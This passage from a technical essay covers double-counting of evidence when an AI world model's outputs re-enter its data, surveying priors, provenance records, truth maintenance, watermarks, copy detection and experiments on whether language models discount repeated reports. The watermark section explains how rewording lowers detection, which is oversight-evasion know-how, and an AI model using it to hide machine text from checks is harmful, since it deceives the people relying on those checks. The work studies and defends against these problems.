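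*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) extends the method to e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and remain valid however often the analyst checks them. This would suit developers who keep receiving new labelled outcomes and want to retest a world model's predictions after each batch.

### Simulated data with a limited weight

Prediction-powered inference needs real unlabelled cases, and *PERRY* (2025) explains that the model only labels them. If the model invents the patients as well as their outcomes, the average prediction no longer describes a real population. Dale and colleagues suggest treating such data as prior knowledge. They warn against treating simulated data the same as real data, since simulations are easy to produce and an analyst could keep adding them until they outweighed the real observations.

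A *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, limits this influence by raising the likelihood of an older dataset to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the old data, and a power of 1 counts them in full. If the dataset has n₀ observations, *hdbayes* (2025) describes a₀ × n₀ as the number of observations that the prior is "worth". For example, if 63 of 90 patients in an old trial improved, a power of 1/10 adds the equivalent of nine patients to the new data, with 6.3 improvements and 2.7 failures.

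If the old data describe a slightly different population, they can count as only a limited number of new observations, however many there are. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives this limit for a broad class of models. For a single normal average, the limit is one divided by the squared difference between the two populations' averages, measured in standard deviations. If the old patients' average response differed from the new patients' by 2 mmHg, or 0.2 standard deviations, the limit is 1/0.04, or 25 patients. An old trial with 100 patients should then count as 20, and one with 10,000 as just under 25.

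An analyst can also estimate the power from how well the old and new data agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, with normal or binomial data and a beta prior on the power, the estimate can settle at 0 if the datasets conflict but never at 1, even if they agree perfectly. Estimating the power this way helps guard against conflicting data, but it doesn't detect double-counting. A model's simulated patients will tend to agree with the trial that the model learned from, so we shouldn't expect the estimated power to fall to zero, even though zero is the correct weight for an analyst who already has that trial.

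### Catalytic priors

An analyst who uses a *catalytic prior* deliberately double-counts evidence, but only to a limited extent. In *Catalytic Priors*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who has too little data to fit a complex model. The analyst first fits a simpler model, then generates M synthetic observations from it and adds them to the real data, each with a weight of τ/M. Together, the synthetic observations count as τ observations, whatever the value of M. A standard choice for τ is the number of parameters in the complex model.

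Huang and colleagues applied this to a 1980s job-training programme in San Diego. Their model had 24 parameters, so they gave 400 synthetic people a total weight of 24, or 0.06 each. Adding the synthetic people moves the complex model's estimates towards those of the simpler model and keeps them stable.

O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, point out that catalytic priors use the real data twice, since the simpler model was fitted to them. The weight τ limits the effect of this reuse. If synthetic patients reproduce the average of eight real ones, τ = 1 is like counting the data 9/8 times, and the earlier coverage formula gives a nominal 95% interval about 94% coverage. With τ = 8, coverage falls to 83%.

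O'Hagan and Ročková avoid using the same data twice by taking simulated data from an AI model trained on other data. They place a prior on the whole distribution of outcomes, in which the simulations count as α observations. With 100 real patients and α = 25, the simulations make up 20% of the combined distribution. One way to choose α is to resample the real data many times and take the largest value at which the intervals still have their stated coverage.

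A small weight also wastes useful simulations if the analyst could correct their main fault. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, therefore use labelled data to correct the simulated data before including the simulations in the prior. One of their methods adjusts the predicted values to match the distribution of the real outcomes while keeping their rank order.

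They compared corrected and uncorrected priors that had the same total weight as the real data. With equal weights, half of the simulations' average error enters the estimate. If simulated patients respond 2 mmHg too strongly, the estimate is 1 mmHg too high. Collecting more real data while keeping the weights equal only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In their gene-expression experiment, 90% intervals from the uncorrected prior almost never contained the true value. In their census-data experiment, the uncorrected prior's coverage got worse as the real sample grew. The corrected prior brought coverage close to 90% in both experiments.

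The correction is uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of labels. Choi and O'Hagan recommend refitting it on a new resample of the labelled data for every posterior draw, so that the final intervals include this uncertainty. They tested the corrected and uncorrected priors on a skin-disease classifier, using 58 labelled patients and GPT-5.5's predictions for another 235. The corrected prior raised accuracy by up to 4.9 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 for the uncorrected one.

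### Real outcomes and marked predictions

These methods need some real observations that the model has not influenced. In the earlier example with 100 labelled patients, the model overestimated by an average of 2 mmHg. Suppose half of the measurements are actually copies of the model's own predictions. Its error on those 50 patients then appears to be zero, so the measured average error is 1 mmHg and the corrected estimate is 11 mmHg instead of 10. The standard error also falls, from 0.61 to 0.44 mmHg, because half of the errors are zero. The 95% interval runs from about 10.1 to 11.9 mmHg and excludes the true value.

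The analyst also has to know which entries are predictions. In the trial with 50 missing readings, someone who received one completed table with the predictions unmarked would see 100 patients and calculate a variance of 1. They couldn't tell from the numbers which 50 to impute again. A world model's developers would therefore need to identify machine-made entries before applying any of these corrections.

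Even with marked entries, prediction-powered inference corrects an average over many cases, not the probability of a single claim. Suppose a world model gives 10,000 candidate drugs an average probability of 30% of working, and trials of a random 100 show that its probabilities are five percentage points too high on average. The developers can estimate that 25% of the candidates work, but they can't tell from this whether the model has counted a particular drug's trial twice.

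## Recording where each statement came from

Exact subtraction requires knowing which evidence two reports share, and the corrections for predicted data require knowing which entries are predictions. Developers can rarely tell either from a document's text, so they need a record of where each statement came from.

### Why the text is not enough

Bara proves this by comparing two possible worlds. In both, a claim starts at even odds, and a reader receives the same two reports calling it true, each of which is right 80% of the time. In the first world, the second report is a copy of the first, so the correct posterior is 80%. In the second, the reports are conditionally independent, so the correct posterior is 94%.

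Any rule that uses only the reports has to return the same probability in both worlds, even if it knows how accurate the reports are. The best compromise is the midpoint, 87%, which is 7 percentage points too high in the first world and 7 too low in the second. Choosing at random between several answers doesn't reduce the expected error. For reports with accuracy p, Bara shows that the larger of the two errors is at least

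p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

The problem gets worse with more reports. Ten favourable reports justify a probability of 80% if nine are copies, but odds of about a million to 1 if all ten are independent. A model that gives the same probability in both cases must be wrong by at least about 10 points in one of them.

A reader who assigns probabilities to the report being a copy or being independent can do better on average, as in the earlier example of a trial report that was equally likely to be old or new. But the averaged answer is still too high if the report is a copy and too low if it is independent. No rule that uses only the text can both ignore every copy and fully count every independent report.

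Similar wording can suggest that reports share a source, and Bara tested how far this clue can mislead. In a variant of the earlier revenue-memo experiment, the language model gave a short rationale with each estimate. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports drew either on one memo or on four independent ones. Bara then replaced the rationales with template text, similar in some sets of reports and dissimilar in others, but left the estimates unchanged. A program grouped the reports by the similarity of their rationales, as a deduplication filter would.

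Dissimilar wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.04, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a threshold tuned on other companies, the program wrongly merged 62% of similarly worded pairs from different memos and wrongly separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. No other threshold brought the larger of these two error rates below 85%. Bara designed the rewording as an artificial stress test, so the figures don't measure how often wording causes errors in such filters in ordinary use.

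### What a useful record contains

Bara describes a provenance graph whose nodes can be observations, datasets, documents, models and reports. An arrow from one node to another means that information from the first was available when someone produced the second. Following the arrows backwards from a report leads to its evidence roots.

Each original source of evidence needs a stable identifier. A clinical trial may appear as a preprint, a journal article and a press release, and a shared registration number would show that all three report the same evidence. The record should also give the strength of each source's evidence, for example as a likelihood ratio, so that readers know how much to subtract if they have already counted it.

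A model's statement may draw on its training data as well as the documents in its prompt. The record therefore needs the model's version and its training cut-off, the date after which no data entered its training set. The cut-off rules out later trials as sources unless the user supplied them with the question, so the record should also include any material that came with the question.

The source of a statement is easier to record when it is the world model's own predecessor, if the successor has all of the predecessor's data and the question the predecessor answered included no outside material. A reliable link from the quotation to the model version is then enough, without tracing the answer back to individual trials.

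### Truth maintenance and database provenance

Computer scientists have kept records of this kind since the 1970s. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the name "truth maintenance system" to Jon Doyle's 1978 MIT master's thesis, which described a separate module that manages the beliefs of a problem-solving program. Doyle later explained that such a system records what it computed from what, and uses these records, called reasons or justifications, to trace the consequences of a change.

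For example, a program might conclude that a drug lowers blood pressure because a trial was positive and its methods were sound. It might then conclude that doctors should consider the drug for a certain group of patients. If the journal retracts the trial, the program follows the justifications forward and withdraws both conclusions, unless another justification still supports them.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, from the 1980s, stores for each conclusion the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. If either of two trials would establish that the drug works, the conclusion has two such sets, one for each trial. A paraphrase of the first trial gives another derivation but adds no new set, because it depends on the same trial.

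Databases use similar bookkeeping. In one common form of provenance, the system labels each row of a query's result with the identifiers of the input rows that contributed to it. When a query combines two rows, the new row receives the identifiers of both.

Classical truth maintenance decides whether a program should believe a conclusion, and a second proof doesn't strengthen the belief. A world model needs probabilities, and a second independent trial that supports a conclusion should raise its probability. The model therefore has to combine evidence from different roots while counting each root only once.

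### Counting each root once

A set union does this, because a set contains each of its members only once. If reports 1 to k have root sets R₁ to Rₖ, and the roots are conditionally independent given the truth, then

log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of λ(e) over every root e in R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ,

where λ(e) is the logarithm of the root's likelihood ratio. The table applies this to the drug example, starting from even odds. T₁ is the first trial, with a ratio of 4, and T₂ is the research group's own small trial, with a ratio of 2.

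| Document | Derived from | Roots | Odds it states or implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | First trial's patients | T₁ | 4 to 1 |
| Model's answer | Trial report | T₁ | 4 to 1 |
| Review article | Model's answer | T₁ | 4 to 1 |
| Research group's paper | Model's answer and the group's patients | T₁, T₂ | 8 to 1 |

Multiplying the four stated odds gives 512 to 1. The union of the root sets is {T₁, T₂}, and multiplying the ratios of these two trials gives the correct 8 to 1. Another hundred reviews of the first trial would not change the union, so the rule is idempotent. Unlike the cautious rules for unknown overlap, it still gives new trials their full weight. For two reports, it is equivalent to adding their log-odds and subtracting the shared part once.

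The union gives the right answer only if the roots have no errors in common. Bara notes that separate datasets can sample the same population and that independent sensors can share environmental noise. Two trials that used the same faulty monitor would be two roots, but counting both in full would overstate the evidence. For such roots, the reader needs both the graph and a model of how strongly their errors are correlated.

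If independent evidence has more influence, authors may also have a reason to falsify the record by hiding a common source. Others may have good reasons for secrecy. A journalist, for example, may want to show that two reports came from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might show that two root sets don't overlap, without revealing the roots, but leaves the design for future work.

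### How Scientist AI labels its data

The Scientist AI design in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires a record of who said what. Before training, a process called contextualization turns raw sources into statements and labels each as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, along with the source, venue and date.

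The process treats a source as a communication act unless it has good grounds for factual syntax. Even claims in scientific papers belong in this category, as Bengio explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design. The 2026 paper gives the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ that stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that the FAQ made this claim. That record is true even though the claim is false, so the system can learn from it without treating the claim as true.

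According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the aim is to learn from human text without absorbing people's goals and biases as if they were established facts. The labels also help with exact duplicates. Each statement corresponds to a variable that is either true or false, and a record of the statement gives its value as true. An exact duplicate with the same author, venue and date refers to the same variable, so it adds only the fact that data collection picked the record twice. A paraphrase by another author refers to a new variable, so it can still be double-counted.

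The truth of a claim is a *latent variable*: the model has to infer it because the data don't show it directly. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain a record. If a record shows that someone claimed X, the proposals must include "X is true", and the predictor assigns this a probability. In his talk, Bengio mentions the writer's intentions as another possible cause of the claim. Training on these explanations gives the system practice with factual syntax even in fields where most sources are communication acts.

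Bengio and colleagues have a separate rule for the effects of released predictions. These effects stay out of the current dataset, but developers may add them to a later one, only as ordinary contextualized observations. Developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor based on how each version's predictions turned out after release. The rule is meant to prevent training from rewarding predictions that steer the world. Under this rule, a journal article that quotes the old 80% would still enter the next dataset, as a communication act by the article's author.

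The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare labelling errors and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake. Bengio adds in the talk that developers must secure the pipeline and verify that text attributed to a web page came from it. This check can confirm who published a sentence, but it can't show where the author got the claim.

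### What the label leaves open

Labelling a sentence as "A wrote X" keeps the system from automatically treating X as true, but it doesn't show whether A relied on the model. The original trial report and its retellings may have the same label. The patients' readings can enter the dataset as factual observations, but the report's sentence "the drug lowers blood pressure" is a communication act, like a later author's quotation of the model's answer.

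The successor therefore has to infer the dependence. Suppose it already has the first trial, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that the drug is effective, and then receives ten papers by different authors, all calling the drug effective. An author who ran an independent trial reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. An author who relied on the older model always repeats its favourable verdict.

If the successor gives each author a separate 90% probability of having relied on the model, a favourable paper has a probability of 0.98 if the drug works and 0.92 if it doesn't. Each paper has a likelihood ratio of 1.07. Ten papers raise the odds that the drug works from 4:1 to 7.5:1, and a hundred raise them above 2,000:1, so strong suspicion about each paper slows the growth in confidence but doesn't stop it.

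A successor could instead assign equal probability to two theories: that all ten authors relied on the model, or that all ten ran their own trials. Ten independent trials of a drug that works would all be positive only 11% of the time, so the authors' agreement favours the first theory. The odds that the drug works therefore rise only to 4.4 to 1, and a hundred unanimous papers would leave them at almost exactly 4 to 1. But if all ten authors had run their own trials, this successor would discount nearly all of the evidence from them.

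The result therefore depends on which theories of the literature the system considers and on their prior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations to rely mostly on facts about the world, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. For example, "the drug works" is a short explanation for ten favourable papers. The explanation that ten authors read the same answer is longer, because it must also link that answer to each paper. If nothing in the dataset shows what the authors had read, a prior that favours short theories could lead the system to wrongly choose the first explanation.

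### Logs of the model's outputs

Developers can provide some of this missing evidence, which can be useful even if it isn't conclusive. If it raises the probability that a paper's author relied on the model from 50% to 90%, the paper's likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.07.

The most direct source of this information is a log of every question and answer, with the date and model version. Scientist AI's variables for released predictions already identify each prediction by the dataset it was based on and the question it answered. Since an answer is the output of a computation, the next dataset could record "version 1 answered 0.80" in factual syntax.

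A complete log is most reliable for ruling out dependence. If nobody asked the model about a drug before a paper appeared, the author can't have taken a direct answer about it from the model. A match between the log and a paper is weaker evidence of dependence, because two people can easily arrive at "80%" separately, though a distinctive sentence that appears in both probably has a common source. A log also misses answers from other companies' models and from copies of the model that run outside the developer's servers. Searching it may expose users' confidential questions.

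### Watermarks and machine-text detection

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's text as the model writes it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then favours words from one half. Someone with the key can later check for the watermark by counting how many words come from the favoured halves.

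Suppose 75% of the words in a watermarked passage come from the favoured halves, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A 200-word passage then has about 150 favoured words instead of 100, which is seven standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. If an editor rewrites the passage so that only a fifth of the original word choices still count, the expected number of favoured words falls to 110. Ordinary text has that many or more by chance about 8% of the time.

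Short quotations are even harder to detect. "The drug works with probability 0.8" has only six words. Even if the watermark favoured all six, the same would be true of one in 64 ordinary sentences of that length, so a large corpus would contain many false matches. An author who repeated only the number would leave no watermark.

Unlike watermarks, detectors that look for machine-like style don't need the developer's cooperation. But both only give evidence about who chose the words, and a world model needs a record of where the claim came from. A paper that a model only polished can still report new evidence, and another author may repeat the model's 80% in their own words.

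A style detector would help little in the biomedical literature. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing. Suppose 2% of papers took a judgment about the world from a model, and all of those papers showed such signs. Even if a detector identified assisted writing perfectly, a flagged paper would have only about a 2.2% chance of being one of them. Discarding every flagged paper would remove most of the new measurements.

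### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Two honest sources will often agree because they are both right, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error independently, so a shared error is evidence about where the claim came from. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false reports that spread widely, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a story about a second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

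Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that an independent source gives a false value with probability ε, that each question has n equally likely false values, and that a copier copies any given value with probability c. If two sources share t true values and f false ones and disagree on d others, the odds that one copied from the other are

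prior odds × [1 + cε/(1 − ε)]ᵗ × [1 − c + cn/ε]ᶠ × (1 − c)ᵈ.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while each shared false value multiplies them by about 40. Each disagreement divides the odds by 5.

Their example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about everyone. Another is wrong about three people, and two more copied from it, one exactly and one with a single change. A majority vote counts the three related sources separately and gets three researchers wrong. With the values above, the odds of copying between the faulty source and its exact copy rise by a factor of about 94,000. For the two sources outside this group, which share three true values and disagree on two others, the odds fall by a factor of 14. Ignoring the two copiers gives the right answer for four researchers, and giving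 more weight to accurate sources settles the fifth.

This calculation requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which values are true and estimating which sources depend on others. Their method still counts part of a copier's vote, because the copier may have checked some values or added its own. They report significantly better accuracy on synthetic and real data, even in tests that broke some of their assumptions.

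A world model's correct answers are the hardest to trace this way. If the drug works, ten authors who repeat the model's answer share no mistake, and each shared answer is only weak evidence of copying. Yes-or-no claims are also hard to trace because there is only one way to be wrong. Setting n to 1, which is outside the range Dong and colleagues consider, lowers the factor for a shared error from 40 to about 4. Unusual details are more useful. Two papers that both give a drug a probability of 81.37% very probably share a source, though this evidence is lost if either paper rounds the number.

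Dong and colleagues also assume that sources do not copy in a loop. A world model can violate this assumption by learning from journals whose authors quote it. Treating each model version and journal issue as a separate source removes the loop, because later documents can't influence earlier ones.

### Holding back older data

Data from before a model's release can't contain its answers, so developers can keep an older dataset as a reference if its dates are reliable. A web page may keep its original date after someone edits it, so using an archived copy is safer than relying on the page's own date. Developers would need an even earlier cut-off to exclude the output of other language models as well. Older data can also contain double-counting by people, for example when several reviews cover the same trial.

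A world model that used only these data would miss every later trial and become more outdated each year. Developers could instead use the older data as a check. They would first use the older data and any later measurements to compute the probability that the drug works, then add the later communication acts and compute it again. If the probability rose from 80% to 94% without any new measurement, the increase would have come from what people had written. The rise could be justified, because some of those people may have unpublished evidence, but developers would know which claims to trace first.

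## Whether language models use provenance when they have it

A record of sources prevents double-counting only if the model uses it when updating. In late 2026, several groups tested whether language models do this by giving them reports and information about the reports' sources. Some models did not use the information. Others identified a shared source when asked but still counted its evidence twice. Two of the strongest models came very close to the exact posterior, but only when the prompt stated how strongly the reports depended on each other.

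### Provenance in the hands of a formula

In the revenue-memo experiment, Bara used a small language model only to read the memos and a formula to do the updating. Each memo described a fictional company with three business segments. It gave the first segment's revenue directly, the second as a percentage of the first, and the third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The experiments took more than 20,000 model calls. To check that the model couldn't guess the answers from its training, Bara also asked it to estimate revenue from the company names alone. Those estimates had almost no relation to the true figures.

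As described earlier, a formula that treated every reading as independent had 94.0% coverage with one reading of a memo and 26.3% with 32. Averaging the 32 readings reduced the typical error only from 96 to 87, on a scale where the average company's revenue was 500. If the reading errors had been independent, the typical error would have fallen to about 52, but the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

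Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied how many memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, the independence formula had 40% coverage, compared with 86% for a formula that accounted for the shared memo. When each report had its own memo, both formulas had 92.7% coverage. The independence formula therefore failed because of the shared source rather than the number of reports.

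In the first version of the test of wording against ancestry, described in the previous section, Bara asked the model to write in different styles. The style affected how accurately the model read the memos, so the final version used template text. For four reports on one memo, switching from similar to dissimilar rationales lowered coverage by 12.5 percentage points for a formula that grouped reports by wording. The switch did not change coverage for the formula that used the true sources.

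The experiment covers one small model and one kind of arithmetic problem. It shows that a well-designed formula can avoid most of the overconfidence when given a correct record, but not that a language model would use the record the same way.

### Language models as judges of repeated news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four language models news reports and asked whether the claims in them were true. Eighty of the claims were lies about invented people, so the models had almost no evidence except the reports. The table gives the percentage of these lies that each model accepted.

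| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

Three copies of a report should be no more convincing than the report alone. For Llama and phi4 they were far more convincing, and the note made no significant difference. Llama responded only to the number of outlets, and accepted none of the lies when a single outlet had printed all three copies.

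With ten copies, though, Llama accepted 44% of the lies and phi4 50%, both less than with three, so these models do not add a fixed amount of log-odds for each copy. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit, and Metales and colleagues counted these as not accepted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overcorrected. It accepted a single report 64% of the time and should have accepted three copies from one source equally often, but it accepted none. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error with ten copies, accepting 93% of the lies after one report but only 20% after ten copies with the note.

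Forcing a choice between true and false may explain part of this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with one report, so the gap was much smaller.

The models found paraphrases harder to discount than copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every lie that appeared in three different wordings, and 36% even with a note that the three were rewrites of one story. A world model's answers are likely to return to it as evidence in many wordings, usually without such a note. But all four models tested are older than the current leaders, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its smallest reasoning budget.

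### Recognising a shared trial and still counting it twice

A stronger model made a different mistake with medical papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used the fact that one clinical trial often produces several publications. For example, the STRIVE trial, which tested whether the drug erenumab reduces migraines, produced a main report and then an analysis of the same patients. Another trial, ARISE, tested the same drug on different patients.

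Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report, a later STRIVE analysis and a paper on ARISE, and asked which of the last two came from an independent study. It correctly chose ARISE in all ten calls. In five separate calls, they gave it the two STRIVE papers and asked it to assess the evidence for the drug. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration every time. The same happened with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney drug.

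The recognition question is easier because it reveals that independence matters and offers only two choices. In the assessment, GPT-5.5 had to apply the distinction without being asked directly which paper was independent and without seeing its earlier answers.

An explicit instruction helped in two later sets of trials, on HIV treatment and lung cancer. Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial. In both sets, the number of calls in which the model overcredited the repeated trial fell from four out of five to none, and it still credited the independent trial.

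Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, also sometimes recognised shared trials and then overcredited them. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B chose the independent study in only five of ten calls, the score a model would get by always picking the paper in the same position. The comparisons between models are incomplete because the open models often broke the required answer format. Each model had 550 planned calls. GPT-5.5 gave valid answers to all of them, while the others each gave between 395 and 480.

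The main measure in this study is a yes-or-no label, so it doesn't show how much a repeated trial would change a probability. A second paper on the same trial can also contain useful details, which the model would be right to use as long as it doesn't count the paper as another study.

Telling a model about sources can also weaken its response to new evidence. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), which Shao and colleagues cite, tested how language models count restated evidence. Statements about sources sometimes reduced the models' response to distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 units of log-odds. The reduction is small compared with the 1.39 units from one trial in the drug example, but it would apply to each new document.

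### When the prompt states the dependence

Shao and colleagues also tested language models on the kind of case they had used to score fixed rules, with two sources and three reports from each. The prompt stated the prior, how often each source was right, how often a report reversed its source's reading, and which reports shared a source. This information was enough to compute the exact posterior.

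Shao and colleagues ran 2,976 cases, split equally among four levels of dependence. With no special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the exact posterior by more than 0.1 percentage points in two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in one. When Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a copy or a paraphrase of another, the wording made almost no difference to either model's answer.

The two smaller models made opposite errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted agreeing reports, especially when they were fully dependent. It gave three identical reports from one source the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. From even odds, that would raise the probability to about 86% instead of 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and repeated the prior in more than half its answers.

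Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and became less accurate whenever the other reports added evidence. Their expected Brier loss rose by 0.044 when the reports were independent, and did not change when the reports were fully dependent, because the later reports were then redundant.

The instruction made Haiku less accurate when the dependence between reports from one source was low, and more accurate when it was high. In the table, δ is this dependence, and error is the average squared difference from the exact posterior.

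| Claude Haiku 5.5 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight of three agreeing reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Haiku's weight without the instruction | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Error without the instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| Error with the instruction | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |

Luna's error fell by 0.014 when the reports were independent, even though Luna rarely followed the rule. The instruction made it repeat the prior less often, which reduced the error more than discarding reports increased it.

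Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the model that copies add nothing, that the value of other reports depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models but helped little. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once rule.

The near-perfect results depended on the numbers in the prompt. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words, using four ordered levels. Opus then came within 0.1 percentage points of the posterior in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the numbers.

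Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the reference posterior used figures that the models could no longer see. Both models still adjusted their weights as the described dependence changed, and some errors were modest. At δ = 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70. Starting from even odds, this would give a probability of about 76% instead of 74%. The follow-up was exploratory and took place after the main run, so the prompt change may not explain the whole difference.

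The gap between the larger and smaller models may also be partly due to how much reasoning they did. Opus and Sol ran with low-effort reasoning, while Haiku and Luna ran without it. Haiku could still write out its working before answering. Under a later prompt that ruled this out, it came within 0.1 points of the exact answer in 75 of 998 cases, down from 375.

Few readers of real papers would have this much information. The successor model in the drug example might know that ten papers cite one another, but nobody would tell it how correlated their errors are. A world model would have to calculate with a known dependence, which Shao and colleagues tested, and also take a shared trial into account without an explicit instruction, which Krishna and colleagues tested in GPT-5.5.

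### Training a model to ignore relayed reports

Developers can train a model to respond correctly to provenance instead of relying on instructions. Huang and colleagues did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Each training case asked a yes-or-no question and gave the prior odds, the track record of each source, and a set of reports. For each report, the prompt stated which earlier reports it relied on and whether it added a new observation or only relayed an old one.

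Ordinary training taught the models the correct probability for several versions of each case. The new method also compared the versions, and penalised a model if its log-odds changed when only relayed reports were added, or if the same new observation had a different effect after a long series of relays. The correct log-odds came from counting each evidence root once, as in the set-union rule described earlier.

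The main tests used unfamiliar topics, longer chains of relays, new wording and other changes from the training cases. A separate test added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous probability. The table gives results in log-odds, averaged over three training runs per model.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | New method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 91% |
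| Phi-4-mini | Drift after eight relays | 1.11 | 0.12 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | Error in response to new evidence | 0.75 | 0.41 | 44% |

A drift of 1.01 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, while a drift of 0.09 changes them by less than 10%. The response to new evidence is still imprecise after the new training, with an error of 0.40, or a factor of about 1.5 in the odds.

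A model could avoid drift by ignoring all later reports. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same result, where only the stated origin differed. One report was a copy, which should not change the log-odds, and the other was a new observation, which should. After ordinary training, the difference between a model's responses to the two reports was only 3% of the correct size for Qwen and 7% for Phi. After the new training, it was 78% and 77%. The models therefore barely used the stated origin after ordinary training, even though the prompts contained it.

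The new method used 13 versions of each case, compared with seven in ordinary training, over the same number of training steps. The new method's probabilities were also slightly less accurate on average in the main tests, mostly because of cases with unfamiliar priors and track records.

### A simulated feedback loop

Huang and colleagues also built the closest test of re-ingestion among these experiments. In each of three rounds, the model gives a probability, which enters its prompt as a new report. Simulated people then relay the model's report, and their relays enter the prompt too. None of these reports contains new evidence.

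The number of relays ranges from one to three and increases with the product of the model's confidence and the simulated people's trust in the model. Confidence is 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at 0% or 100%. After each answer, the new trust is 60% of the old trust plus 40% of the model's confidence.

Suppose the initial trust is 0.8 and the model gives a probability of 80%. Its confidence is 0.6, trust becomes 0.72, and two relays follow. If the model had given 98.5% instead, trust would have risen to 0.87 and three relays would have followed. An overconfident answer therefore produces more repetitions, and a model that counts them will become even more confident.

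After the third round, the model receives one new observation. Huang and colleagues ran this test 128 times for each trained model, using 64 cases with high and low initial trust. They measured drift during the loop, error in the response to the new observation, and error in the final log-odds. The new method reduced all three by 65% to 77% for Qwen and by 79% to 91% for Phi, compared with ordinary training.

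Unlike most models of re-ingestion, this simulation includes the possibility that people repeat confident answers more often. But the simulated people follow a fixed formula, and the prompt correctly labels every relay. In the drug example, this is like every journal article stating whether its verdict came from the old model. The method trains a model to use provenance that someone else has supplied, but doesn't help it discover that a paper relied on the old model.

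### Correlation neglect in people

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) showed that people can also fail to use provenance they have been given. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals. Some saw four independent signals. Others saw the first signal and three averages, each of the first signal and one of the other three. This second group knew how the averages were made, so both groups had the same information.

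Suppose the first signal is 20 and the other three are all 10. The correct estimate is the average of all four, 12.5. A participant in the second group sees 20, 15, 15 and 15. Averaging these numbers gives 16.25, which is too high because each 15 is already an average of the first signal and one of the others. To correct this, the participant can double each 15 and subtract 20, which recovers the three signals of 10.

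Many participants didn't make this correction, and their estimates were too close to the shared signal. Most could do the arithmetic. Enke and Zimmermann found that drawing people's attention to the underlying signals greatly changed their estimates.

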